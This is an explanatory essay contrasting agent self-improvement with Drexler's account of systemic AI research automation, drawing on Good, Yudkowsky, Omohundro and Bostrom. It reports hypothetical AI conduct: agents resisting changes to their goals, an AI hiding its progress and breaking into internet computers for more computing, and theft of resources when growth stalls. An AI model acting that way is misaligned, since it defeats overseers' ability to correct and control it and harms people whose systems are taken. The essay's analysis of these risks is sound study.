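# Recursive improvement of AI technology and recursive self-improvement by an agent

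## Two accounts of how AI could speed up its own progress

Building artificial intelligence involves doing research, writing code, running experiments and testing the results. AI systems can now do a good deal of that work, so one advance in AI can help produce the next. Writers on AI have described this improvement loop in two ways, often under one name. In recursive self-improvement by an agent, a single goal-directed AI system changes itself, becomes better at changing itself, and repeats the process. In recursive technology improvement, AI systems improve the methods, tools and components that people and machines use to build later AI systems, and those systems do the same in turn, without any system having to alter itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued for this second account at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

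Both loops could produce machines far more capable than any person, and someone who tracked only capabilities might not be able to tell which loop was running. The accounts differ on what does the improving, and therefore on where people worried about safety should look.

### Good's argument

The argument behind both accounts comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. He published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), but had already raised the idea in a 1959 report on perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. There he remarked that people could set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

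The 1965 version goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many people who quote the passage leave out that condition. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, included it when he quoted Good in *Technological Singularity*, along with Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.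 No such machine was built in that century, but Good's guess about the hardware has proved more accurate. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry".

Step 3 needs the added premise that people built the machine. By definition the machine designs better than any person, but that alone doesn't show that it can design something better than itself. If people built the machine, then a designer far better than people should be able to build a better one. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, which is a better designer than the machine that designed it.

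The word "unquestionably" is harder to defend. Suppose that a first improvement has size 1, and that one trip round the loop yields a further improvement of size *g*, the loop gain. If *g* stays constant, the next trip yields *g*², and the total is 1 + *g* + *g*² + … For *g* below 1, this sum never exceeds 1/(1 − *g*). If *g* is one half, machines keep designing better machines forever, but the total improvement is never more than twice the first step. If *g* is 1.1, each step is a tenth larger than the one before, and after twenty-five rounds the steps are more than ten times as large as the first. There is an explosion only if *g* stays above 1 for quite a while and the rounds don't become too slow. Good's passage doesn't estimate *g*, and machines could design better machines without causing an explosion.

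Good's argument is also compatible with many kinds of loop, because it doesn't depend on where the loop runs. He wrote about *designing* machines, and his argument doesn't require a machine to rewrite its own workings. In his abstract he predicted that ultraintelligent machines, in the plural, would design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would devise. He did use the singular when he wrote that "the machine" had better be docile, which gives some support to readers who picture one powerful entity.

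### A surgeon and a toolmaking trade

Imagine a surgeon who operates on her own brain to become a better surgeon. Each operation improves the skill and judgement she brings to the next one, but a slip may injure the only person able to repair the damage. Even a successful operation might change what she wants from the next.

A toolmaking trade improves in another way. A workshop uses an accurate lathe to cut the screws and spindles for a more accurate one. Other workshops buy the new lathe and use it to make finer gauges, which help someone else build a better milling machine. No lathe works on itself, and the old one is still only as accurate as when it arrived, but the trade as a whole can now make things that it couldn't make before.

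Good's four steps fit recursive self-improvement by an agent and recursive improvement of AI technology equally well. The two readings are about equally old. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was an early advocate of the agent version. In 1966 he wrote of programs with a real capacity for self-improvement and of a machine that would improve both itself and its model of itself.

Current usage blurs the two accounts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses the phrase in much the same way in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), and compares the process to a 3D printer company. The word "self" obscures the fact that a successor, a later AI system that an earlier one helped to build, is a separate system. If one AI does all the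 work of building its successor, the case falls between the surgeon and the toolmakers, because it has a single designer, as the surgeon's case does, and produces something new, as the toolmakers do.

### What a modern AI system consists of

Whether a machine has "rewritten itself" depends on what it is made of, and Good could not have known what today's systems would be made of. Their parts change in different ways.

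An AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a passage of text into the next word or a photograph into a label. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine which output a given input produces. A program sets them during training. It feeds examples to the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In reinforcement learning, a variant of training, the model produces various attempts and the program adjusts the weights to favour those that earned higher scores.

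A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The developer can copy them to thousands of computers, and answering questions does not change them. A person, by contrast, can hardly practise a craft without learning something from it. Drexler asks his readers to imagine an expert who has taken a drug that prevents new long-term memories from forming. The expert could still solve problems brilliantly, and we would still call that intelligence. This condition would be unusual in a person but is standard practice in AI, where each released version of a system can be a "fixed, stable software object". An AI therefore does not become more capable simply by working unless somebody builds a mechanism for it to do so.

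A model usually runs inside a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that gives the model its instructions, stores notes for it, and runs the searches or commands it writes. The scaffold complicates the contrast with human learning, because notes saved on Monday can change what the system does on Tuesday even though the model's weights have not changed.

With a suitable scaffold, a model can work as an agent, a system that chooses actions in the world to pursue goals. The term has no sharp definition, as Drexler (2018) acknowledged in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He said he would call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals and if it plans and interacts with the world, a description that fits a self-driving car.

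A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. His favourite example is translation. He imagines a translator that knows more about history, chemistry and human motives than any person does, and uses all of it to translate books. It would still be a function from one string of characters to another, and he does not count it as an agent. Some agents do provide services, such as a self-driving car. Drexler stresses that a system providing a service does something that somebody wants, in bounded time and with bounded resources.

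"The AI improved itself" can describe several different events. Suppose a company sets a coding agent to work overnight. The agent might rewrite its own scaffold, which would give it better tools but leave its weights, the part that does the thinking, unchanged. Of the cases described here, this one comes closest to the surgeon. The agent might instead run further training on a copy of its weights, in which case the original weights would stay in use unless someone swapped in the copy. Or it might write a better training program, which the company then uses to train a new model from scratch. In that case the agent itself doesn't change, and the company may retire it once the new model is ready.

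### The origin of Drexler's report

Drexler became known for molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build things atom by atom. Minsky chaired his doctoral committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and around 1990 they discussed AI safety. Minsky told him to write up his ideas. Drexler said in his 2018 talk that he had only just done so, after "decades of procrastination on something important".

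By then Drexler was working at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that closed in 2024, across the hall from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Discussion of advanced AI, much of it shaped by Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), mostly concerned powerful agents. Drexler responded with a series of documents that he circulated between December 2016 and November 2018. The institute published them in 2019 as a technical report of forty loosely connected sections. In the preface, he says he was motivated by a growing gap between models that equate advanced AI with powerful agents and the AI that was emerging, which he saw as an expanding set of capabilities in which agency is optional.

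In the talk, he also argued that this gap arose because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so people started from the intelligent systems they did know, namely actors like themselves, and abstracted until they had a rational agent with goals. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by a long-time reader, describes "a deep rejection of anthropomorphism" as one cornerstone of his outlook. In the 1980s Drexler had written about molecular assemblers that copy themselves, and about what might happen if they ran out of control, but he later argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-copying devices. His view of AI is similar in that he still expects a powerful technology but doesn't assume it must be built around a self-reproducing or self-rewriting machine.

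AI research and development consists of many technical tasks, which AI can take over piece by piece, as it can other human work. Progress in AI then speeds up further progress, and the recursion is "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". This process might produce agents that transform themselves, but it can run without them. Drexler calls general AI in this form comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a pool of services that includes the service of developing new ones.

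Drexler doesn't reject Good's idea of an accelerating feedback process, which he calls "quite general and plausible". He objects only that people have commonly identified it with one specific and risky way of bringing it about. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he more bluntly classes the monolithic self-modifying machine as "mythology", but he doesn't claim that such a machine is impossible. In the 2019 report, he expects that AI services able to build almost anything could also build self-modifying agents, and that somebody probably will build them unless others actively prevent it. He disagrees with the agent account about what drives progress and what comes first.

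In both accounts, it is unclear what exactly improves. The natural answer for the surgeon is that she herself does, but an AI system that has replaced its weights, its code and perhaps its goals may no longer be the system that began the process. If the toolmakers' technology is what improves, it is unclear whether that means only the software or also includes the chips and the researchers who use both. The distinction between the two accounts also depends on how the process is described. Drexler allows that when new code automatically replaces the old, people may call this "self modification" if they find it convenient to treat the process as internal to the system.

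Inspectors who rely only on the account of recursive self-improvement by an agent could wait for one machine to start rewriting itself and miss many ordinary tools that together improve AI faster. If they instead look only for tools and services, they could miss an agent working among them.

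## The case for an agent that rewrites itself

Good never estimated his loop gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that it would be high, and his is the most developed case for recursive self-improvement by an agent. He made it in late 2008 in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means a rise in one AI's abilities that takes weeks or hours and leaves it far smarter than anything else around.

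### Improving the work and improving the worker

Yudkowsky traces the solution of any problem back through five levels. For a bridge they are:

- **Object level:** the problem itself, building the bridge.
- **Knowledge:** what the builder knows, such as how gravity works.
- **Metaknowledge:** knowledge of how to find things out, such as scientific method.
- **Cognitive level:** the machinery that does the thinking. In people this is the brain's circuitry, whose workings they can't observe by introspection.
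- **Metacognitive level:** whatever built that machinery. Natural selection built ours, and programmers build an AI's, at least to begin with.

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a chess program. Writing it doesn't change how well the AI can program. Now suppose someone asks it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is also an ordinary programming job, but the AI uses the old method itself, so it can install the new one and become a slightly better programmer. It will then do every later job slightly better, including the next improvement to itself.

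Yudkowsky argues that human history contains nothing quite like an agent rewriting itself. Farming supported more specialists, science taught them better ways to investigate, and knowledge led to more knowledge, but the brains that did all this stayed roughly constant over the last ten thousand years. He thinks people underrate the importance of changing the brain itself because they can see their knowledge but not the algorithms that use it. To show what a change of circuitry does, he compares humans with chimpanzees. He also points to the early AI projects that typed in facts by the thousand and got, in his words, "only a tape recorder playing back human words".

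Hanson replied that one can describe almost any new thing as unprecedented or as another case of something familiar, depending on the abstraction one picks. Yudkowsky answered that we can't judge whether the feedback loop matters using an abstraction too coarse to include it.

Science feeds on itself to some degree, so Yudkowsky needed a way to tell strong feedback loops from weak ones. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. If the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, his income rises to $100,500 but doesn't compound, because he spends the interest too. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested four fifths of the interest, the holding would grow by 4 per cent a year and pass $700,000 in fifty years. To test a loop, Yudkowsky imagines the friend receiving an unexpected $10,000. The loop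 is strong if the windfall noticeably raises his later earning power, and weak if it has little effect.

He then applied the test to computer chips, which engineers were already using computers to design. He guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, the engineers might double chip power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. He contrasted this with a world in which the engineers, and everyone else, are software running on the chips they make. The first doubling takes eighteen months. Everyone then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and the infinite series would fit into three years. Physical limits would stop it at some point, and Yudkowsky doesn't offer the scenario as a forecast. But if these engineers were given chips from six doublings ahead, their progress would speed up 64-fold as measured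 by an outside clock.

The seventeen-month figure is a guess. One reader objected that nobody could simulate the latest chips on ten-year-old hardware. Yudkowsky replied that a cluster of old machines would be enough, but neither gave figures.

In Yudkowsky's example, the engineers who live on their own chips are an entire economy of separate people. None of them rewrites his own mind, and most run on hardware that somebody else designed. The loop is strong because the researchers get faster on every round, whereas human chip designers think at the same speed however good their computers become. Strong recursion in this sense requires whatever does the research to keep improving, but it doesn't require a single agent that does the research on itself. Yudkowsky's best illustration of a strong loop therefore resembles the toolmaking trade more than the surgeon.

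### Fizzling out or running away

If a bond's owner spends the interest, the total paid out grows in proportion to time, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests the interest, the rate of growth depends on the amount accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and growth is exponential. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the history of intelligence. Under roughly constant pressure from natural selection, brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace. Roughly constant brains then produced knowledge at an exponential or faster pace. If that knowledge is now used to improve the brain, he argues, the process "should either flatline or blow up". In his view, progress at a pace people could comfortably follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a condition he calls the soft-takeoff keyhole.

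One of his examples of the flatline, in *Recursion, Magic* (2008), is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose somebody runs it on its own code and it becomes 20 per cent faster, which gives it time to find a few more optimizations. The second pass brings the total gain to 24 per cent, the third to 24.8, and it never exceeds 25. Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, a loop gain of 0.2.

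EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, got further. It worked by rules of thumb, including rules for changing rules, which it could apply to themselves. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to extremes. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Then it ran out of useful changes, even though Lenat pruned its rules by hand. Yudkowsky explains that EURISKO could rewrite itself but didn't really understand what it was rewriting. So, on his own evidence, access to its own code is not enough for an agent to achieve runaway self-improvement.

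The case for the keyhole being narrow rests on how sharply compounding processes diverge around break-even. Take a first improvement of size 1 followed by fifty more rounds:

| Loop gain | Size of the last improvement | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | just under 10 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 51 |
| 1.1 | 117 | about 1,280 |

The gain rises by less than a quarter between the top and bottom rows, while the total rises by a factor of almost 130. But the table doesn't show how long a round takes. If each takes a year, people have half a century to react even in the bottom row. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) similarly objected that the growth rate *m* in the equation d*y*/d*t* = *my* can take any value, so no line divides fast from slow. Another reader asked how someone who declines to predict the trajectory can rule out a gentle one. Yudkowsky answered that the speeds people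 find manageable are a small part of the possible range, much as liveable temperatures are rare in the universe. This is a fair reply if we know nothing about what sets the pace. It is weaker if we know that the process has to wait for experiments, factories or training runs, because it will then take at least as long as they do.

Yudkowsky is more guarded in his later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Its central idea is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking ability a system gets when it uses the ability it has to get better algorithms, or faster or more computers. He introduces it with the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The equivalent of the loop gain was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. In Fermi's reactor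 *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The level grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from each fission came late, from the decay of its products. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had brought *k* to 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each round would have been far shorter at the same gain.

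Yudkowsky then sets out three possible values for AI:

1. **Below 1, a fizzle.** Most problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so work *w* buys an improvement of only log *w*. With logarithms to base 10, a million units of work buys 6 units of improvement. If the AI adds those 6 to its effort and tries again, it gets 6.0000026.
2. **Slightly above 1, a combustion.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AIs join it as additional workers. No one AI contributes more than a sliver of the progress. Growth speeds up by degrees, perhaps until the economy doubles every year or every month. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson.
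3. **Well above 1, an explosion.** One AI finds improvements that let it find more, on a timescale too short for anybody to build a new chip factory, and pulls away from everyone else.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the third is the evolution of our own ancestors. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and the human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. Selection therefore didn't run into steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, even though it had no insight and couldn't use its results to become better at selecting. This counts against the fizzle over the range that evolution crossed. It is much weaker evidence about what lies above that range, or about a designer who takes the easy improvements first. Yudkowsky responds that anyone who proposes such a slowdown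 should explain why it would begin near the human level, since nothing in physics makes that level special. This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question, and he presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

The report also counts well-coordinated groups as agencies, and considers whether one AI "or a global population of AIs" could pass the critical point. The mathematics of returns applies to both. Unlike uranium in a reactor, which doesn't push a control rod back out, an agent whose growth stalls for lack of computing power will look for a way to get more, including by theft if its preferences allow.

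### Why an agent would try

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a goal-seeking AI would have reason to rewrite itself, even if it were built only to play chess. Such a system chooses the action most likely to serve its goal. Improving its own algorithms would make it better at reaching that goal over its whole future, so self-improvement is a good choice for almost any goal. Omohundro calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that a system will have unless its designers counteract it.

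Suppose that the chess machine expects to win 1,000 more games. Rewriting its search procedure would take the time in which it would have won 50 of them, but would increase its wins in the remaining time by a tenth. It would then expect to win 1,045 games, so it should make the change. If the rewrite also had a one in ten chance of permanently breaking the machine, the expected number of wins would fall to about 940, and the machine should not make the change. Omohundro's argument shows that an agent has a reason to improve itself, but drawbacks and risks can outweigh that reason.

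By the same reasoning, an agent has a reason to protect its goal. In economics, a utility function assigns each possible future a number for how desirable it is. An agent uses its present utility function to judge every proposal, including proposals to change that function. The chess machine rejects a change that would make it care only about poker, because that future contains few chess victories. Omohundro compares this with a person who considers trying crack cocaine. The person might be blissful as an addict, but judges that life by the values they hold now. Omohundro allows for obscure exceptions in which the utility function refers to itself, but he expects nearly all other systems to go to great lengths to keep anyone from altering their goals.

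He also expects such systems to write their goals down explicitly, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. A system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving between the three cities, wasting petrol.

Together these arguments describe an agent that may change everything about itself except its goal. Omohundro's reasoning favours gaining capability, but none of the arguments shows that the agent has to do so by rewriting itself. A chess machine built to win games gains just as much from a separate, stronger program that plays on its behalf, provided that the program shares its goal.

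### Bostrom's crossover

Bostrom put the question of speed into a simple ratio in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, states it as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the optimization power or halving the recalcitrance doubles the rate at which the system gets smarter.

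Bostrom expects effort to rise once an AI reaches roughly human level, because success attracts money and people. He thinks resistance may well fall at the same time. The project could buy more hardware, the AI could read much of what humanity has written, or one last insight could make many finished parts work together. He concludes that the step from human level to far beyond it will probably take between minutes and years, though he doesn't exclude decades. After the guide's summary, one participant sensibly objects that a project would probably have used cheap hardware and the internet's text on the way to human level, leaving little of either for a sudden jump. Developers have since trained their models on enormous quantities of text well before anyone could call them superintelligent, which supports the objection about text.

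The most important event in Bostrom's story is the crossover, when the system begins to contribute more to its own progress than everyone else working on it does. From then on, as the system gets smarter, more effort goes into improving it, which makes it smarter still.

When the crossover happens depends on which contributors count as part of the system and which count as its helpers. Suppose that over a year, a company's coding agent accounts for 30 per cent of the improvement in its AI, other models that grade answers and write training examples for 25 per cent, staff for 35 per cent, and outside suppliers for 10 per cent. If the system is the coding agent alone, it is well short of the crossover. If the system is all the company's AI, its share is 55 per cent and the crossover has happened. If the system is the whole company, including staff, its share is 90 per cent, and by that definition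 a company with no AI might have passed the crossover years ago.

Even these percentages are meaningful only if the contributions can be separated. If the agent's code is useless without the staff's choice of experiments, and the experiments are impossible without the code, no one can say which of them drove the result.

To avoid some of the ambiguity, the reading guide redefines the crossover as the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. In its Google example, if search became 10 per cent faster and staff spent half a per cent of their hours searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its working time and make its next improvement that much sooner. Google would cross over only if its products did most of the work of running the company. The new wording is clearer, but it describes a company instead of the AI. The original definition works well for a single isolated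 program, since everything outside the program is a helper, but less well for a model whose developers, graders and copies all contribute to the next version.

### What a single agent would explain

If one agent did pass the crossover, several things would follow that are hard to get from a scattered trade in tools.

An agent that rewrites itself would have one purpose, so it could pursue a better algorithm, more memory and a place to run them as parts of one plan, whereas toolmakers improve whatever their customers will pay for. It could also combine ideas more easily than a group can. A thousand scientists have to persuade each other in words, and some never give up a favourite theory. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky notes that four chimpanzees don't add up to a human, and he contrasts the scientists with one mind that has read all the papers and can connect their contents directly.

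An agent that rewrites itself could improve quickly. Brain size in our lineage grew about fivefold in five million years, and Yudkowsky compares this with a hypothetical program that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. The software changes he has in mind require neither a new factory nor a committee's approval.

It could also be secret. An agent with plans that people would oppose has a strong reason to hide its progress, whereas toolmakers in an open market advertise theirs because they want to sell. In one of his scenarios, an AI running on a thousand processors calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years, so it breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as productive, the work takes five years instead of fifty, and each later improvement applies to far more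 hardware.

Finally, the agent account explains how one actor could get so far ahead that nobody catches up. If two projects start level, and one doubles its capability every month while the other doubles every year, the first will be 2,048 times as capable as the second after twelve months. Such a lead requires the first project to keep its discoveries to itself. Hanson's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether one project could outpace the rest of the economy this way.

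### When training sets the weights

The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2008 reads its own source code, finds a poor algorithm and replaces it. Today's models have little source code of that kind, and neither they nor their developers can read most of the trained weights the way one reads a program. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a community encyclopedia entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, concedes that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than a "seed AI", a system designed for that purpose.

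A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* had anticipated this problem. He predicted that the working code of a real AI would be small and already well optimized, and that the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients. The AI might be unable to reorganize those, and its complexity could grow faster than its understanding of itself. He thought it could still build a better AI, "But 'self' part might not work." Another reader replied that there is nothing magic about "self", since an AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not it calls the result "itself".

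More recent defences mostly make the same argument. In the forum thread *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?*, one participant accepts that the difficulty is real if self-improvement means a model editing its own weights. Another thinks such editing is possible but doubts that it would use computing power as efficiently as giving the model tools and training it further. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to an AI that improves its own files, to one that builds an entirely new system, and even to cases in which people still do nearly all the work. By 2025, Yudkowsky had come to see trained networks that nobody can read as the immediate danger. Their opacity doesn't reassure him, because people can't check what such a system is trying to do.

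This defence preserves the self-improvement loop, but the agent account loses some of what made it distinctive. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks or months, so each round takes longer than Yudkowsky's scenarios assumed and is harder to hide. An agent can still do some things quickly without understanding its weights, such as rewriting its scaffold or starting more copies of itself. But as with EURISKO and the compiler, these quick changes may soon run out.

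Retraining also makes it less certain that the agent's goal will survive. An agent that replaces one algorithm it understands can reasonably expect to keep its goal, but one that trains a successor gets a new set of weights that it may be no better able to read than we are. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including those its own improvement would produce, on much the same grounds that people have for fearing AI. If he is right, Omohundro's two drives conflict, because an agent that wants to protect its goal has a reason not to build the successor that could best pursue it. It might still build one if it found a reliable way to pass on its goal, or it might take the risk if a rival was about to build something more capable first.

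## Drexler's case for improvement of the whole development process

An agent that can improve only by training a successor has to do the work of AI developers. Drexler starts with that work, asking how people make AI systems now, which parts machines could take over, and what happens as they take over more of it. Unreadable weights are less of a problem for his account, because a training program doesn't need to understand the model it trains.

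### From automating tasks to automating AI research

The core of the case is a syllogism:

1. Advances in AI will allow machines to take over and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research and development that machines don't yet do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will allow machines to take over and speed up all of AI research and development, a little at a time.

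The syllogism is valid, and few people would dispute its second premise. Drexler assumes the first "by hypothesis", as something that anyone who takes advanced AI seriously has already granted. A sceptic who thinks machines will never produce a worthwhile new idea can reject that premise, which leaves the conclusion unsupported. The argument therefore works mainly against people who expect AI to do every job except AI research.

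In his 2018 talk, Drexler recalled a senior figure at the AI company DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters, a laborious part of the work, would always need human judgement. Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer fixes before training begins, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Drexler asked, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind then published a paper in which software chose hyperparameters better than people did.

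Like Drexler, Good treated the design of machines as one more task for machines, but he assumed one machine that could do everything. Drexler assumes only that for each task, some AI system will be able to do it, much as a large hospital can treat almost any illness even though no single doctor can. A hospital also needs staff to assign patients to doctors, and a collection of AI systems needs similar coordination. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler treats this coordination as another task to automate, so that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool".

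When Drexler's report came out in 2019, programs had already automated some AI research. They had searched for good hyperparameters, better rules for adjusting weights, and better network designs, but people had first defined what each program could search through. A program might try thousands of ways to stack and connect the layers of a network, but it couldn't propose a kind of layer that nobody had listed. Drexler expected both fundamental innovations and the design of new searches to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He thought the narrow searches still mattered because they let researchers test an idea quickly and fit it together with existing parts. He quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on how much "a bunch of slightly new ideas" can achieve if they work well together.

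Drexler expects the feedback in AI development to get faster as machines take over more tasks, until development runs at a pace with "no obvious limits", though he also thinks people could readily control it. He complains that people who tie an intelligence explosion to a self-rewriting agent have become complacent, because nobody knows how to build such an agent and the danger therefore looks remote. If an explosion needs only more of what laboratories already do, not knowing how to build that agent is no reason to think the danger is remote.

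Drexler calls the end of this process "asymptotically recursive" improvement. Asked about the word "asymptotically" in 2018, he said he was probably abusing it and invited the audience to suggest a better term. He meant that the range of tasks and the quality of the work keep increasing towards some arbitrary limit.

### Where the loop closes

Drexler divides AI work into research, which produces parts and techniques, development, which turns them into working systems, and application, which produces results for users. For a translation program, the work might run as follows:

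1. **Basic research** yields something of general use, such as a new kind of network layer or a faster training method.
2. **The stock of components** grows. It holds the new parts alongside trained models and tools from earlier projects.
3. **The system builder**, which may be a team of people, a program or both, picks parts from the stock and combines them into a design. It trains the design on translated texts, scores the results and revises the design.
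4. **The application**, in this case the finished translator, translates documents for its users.

There is no feedback up to this point, because the translator does no AI research and improving it does not bring the next discovery closer. Feedback comes through the builder, the AI system that builds other AI systems. The builder is itself a product of research and development, as are AI systems that carry out exploratory research. When somebody discovers a better training method, the builder can use it to make a better builder as well as a better translator. The new builder makes better use of the next batch of components, and some of the systems it makes are used as research tools in step 1.

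The loop thus both produces and uses algorithms, training methods and research tools, while translators and driving systems use its results without being part of it. Drexler relies on this division again when he argues that human oversight needn't slow the loop. A coding assistant can belong to both groups, since a company may sell it to customers and also use it to write its next training program.

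The pipeline shows how a loop can exist, but it doesn't show that the loop gain is above 1. Drexler comes closest to a quantitative claim when he writes that automation can raise the amount of AI progress "per unit of human effort without obvious bound". That ratio can rise without AI progress getting any faster. If machines took over the jobs of nine out of ten researchers and did them at the same speed, progress per researcher would go up tenfold, but progress per year wouldn't change. If they also took over all but an hour a week of the last researcher's work, the ratio would go up again, still with no acceleration. For an explosion, each generation of builders and research tools has to speed up the work by enough to make the next generation's gain at least as large, and Drexler's report doesn't estimate whether they would.

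### Building without changing the builder

The model depends on keeping apart several things that come together in a person.

A finished AI product can be separate from the process that develops it. Drexler sees little reason to build the machinery for developing AI into an online translation service or a program that designs aircraft parts. The developer can use far more data, time and computing power to make the translator than the translator will use on a document. Because the product stays the same after release, the developer can also test it thoroughly beforehand.

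Learning can likewise be separate from performance, as it already is in released models with fixed weights. A training program can learn from a million records of other systems' work. Copying the new skill to another machine then takes only as long as a download, whereas a surgeon can pass on her skill only through years of teaching. Even in reinforcement learning, where a model has to act to learn, the reward shapes its behaviour only during training, and the finished system acts without receiving any reward.

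Drexler traces some of the confusion to the word "intelligent", which we use both for a child who learns quickly and for a senior expert who solves hard problems. He argues that definitions of superintelligence since Good's have conflated these meanings, so people tend to picture any highly capable system as one that is always changing.

Finally, a system can build a new capability without modifying itself, which Drexler summarizes as "stable systems build stable systems". A developer who wants a capability needs a system that provides it, and the program that writes that system may itself remain unchanged. For software, this removes much of the importance of the distinction people naturally draw between learning to program, which changes the learner, and programming a machine, which changes the machine.

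The three separations are possible, but that doesn't establish that developers will maintain them. A company could sell a product that keeps learning from its customers, or let a builder install its own replacement overnight. The whole can also change when each part is stable. In the toolmakers example, the lathes never change, yet the trade may be unrecognisable in ten years. Drexler accepts that stable parts could interact in ways nobody intended.

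### Driving data from a fleet

Self-driving cars are Drexler's main example of the separations in practice. A car that learned only from its own trips would learn very slowly. If a hazard, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights, turns up once in a million miles, a car that drives 10,000 miles a year would take a century on average to encounter it. Drexler put Tesla's production of cars with self-driving hardware at roughly 100,000 a year. A fleet of that size would cover a billion miles a year, and one of its cars would encounter the hazard about every nine hours.

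The fleet then improves like this:

1. Each car drives with the same fixed version of the software and records what happens, including its mistakes.
2. A central service pools the recordings and trains a new version on them.
3. The developers test the new version on the hazards that the fleet has reported and on ordinary driving, in case it has become worse at something the old version did well.
4. If the new version passes, the company releases it, every car downloads it, and the recording starts again.

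*N* cars can gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and each car's share of the training cost falls in the same proportion. A $50 million training run would add $500 to the cost of each of 100,000 cars. People learning to drive get no such saving, because each of them has to take the lessons.

Drexler adds that if the developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, any given car's chance of encountering that error is at most 1/*N*, since they can use one car's mistake to correct the whole fleet. But if the company needs two weeks to train, test and release a correction, the fleet will meet the traffic-light lorry about 38 times before the correction arrives. That is still far better than each of 100,000 cars having to learn about the lorry separately.

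No car has modified itself. Each car's software stayed the same between releases, and the learning took place in the central service. That service hasn't become better at developing AI, since it has run the same training program on more data. The fleet therefore shows improvement without self-modification, but not yet recursion.

The same steps could improve a coding assistant. Thousands of copies write programs for customers, the developer pools the records of which programs worked, and a central service trains a new version. The developer's engineers use this version to write a better training program, which will produce the version after that. Unlike the cars, the coding assistant speeds up the work of making its successor.

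### Looking for the self that improves

It is hard to say where self-improvement would take place in a development process of this kind. Drexler lists tasks in AI research that include developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything. If a separate program does each task, the chip designer's work can speed up the search for network designs. The search can then find a network that suits the program for developing training algorithms, and a new algorithm can make the next chip designer cheaper to train. Each program gets a better successor without having worked on itself.

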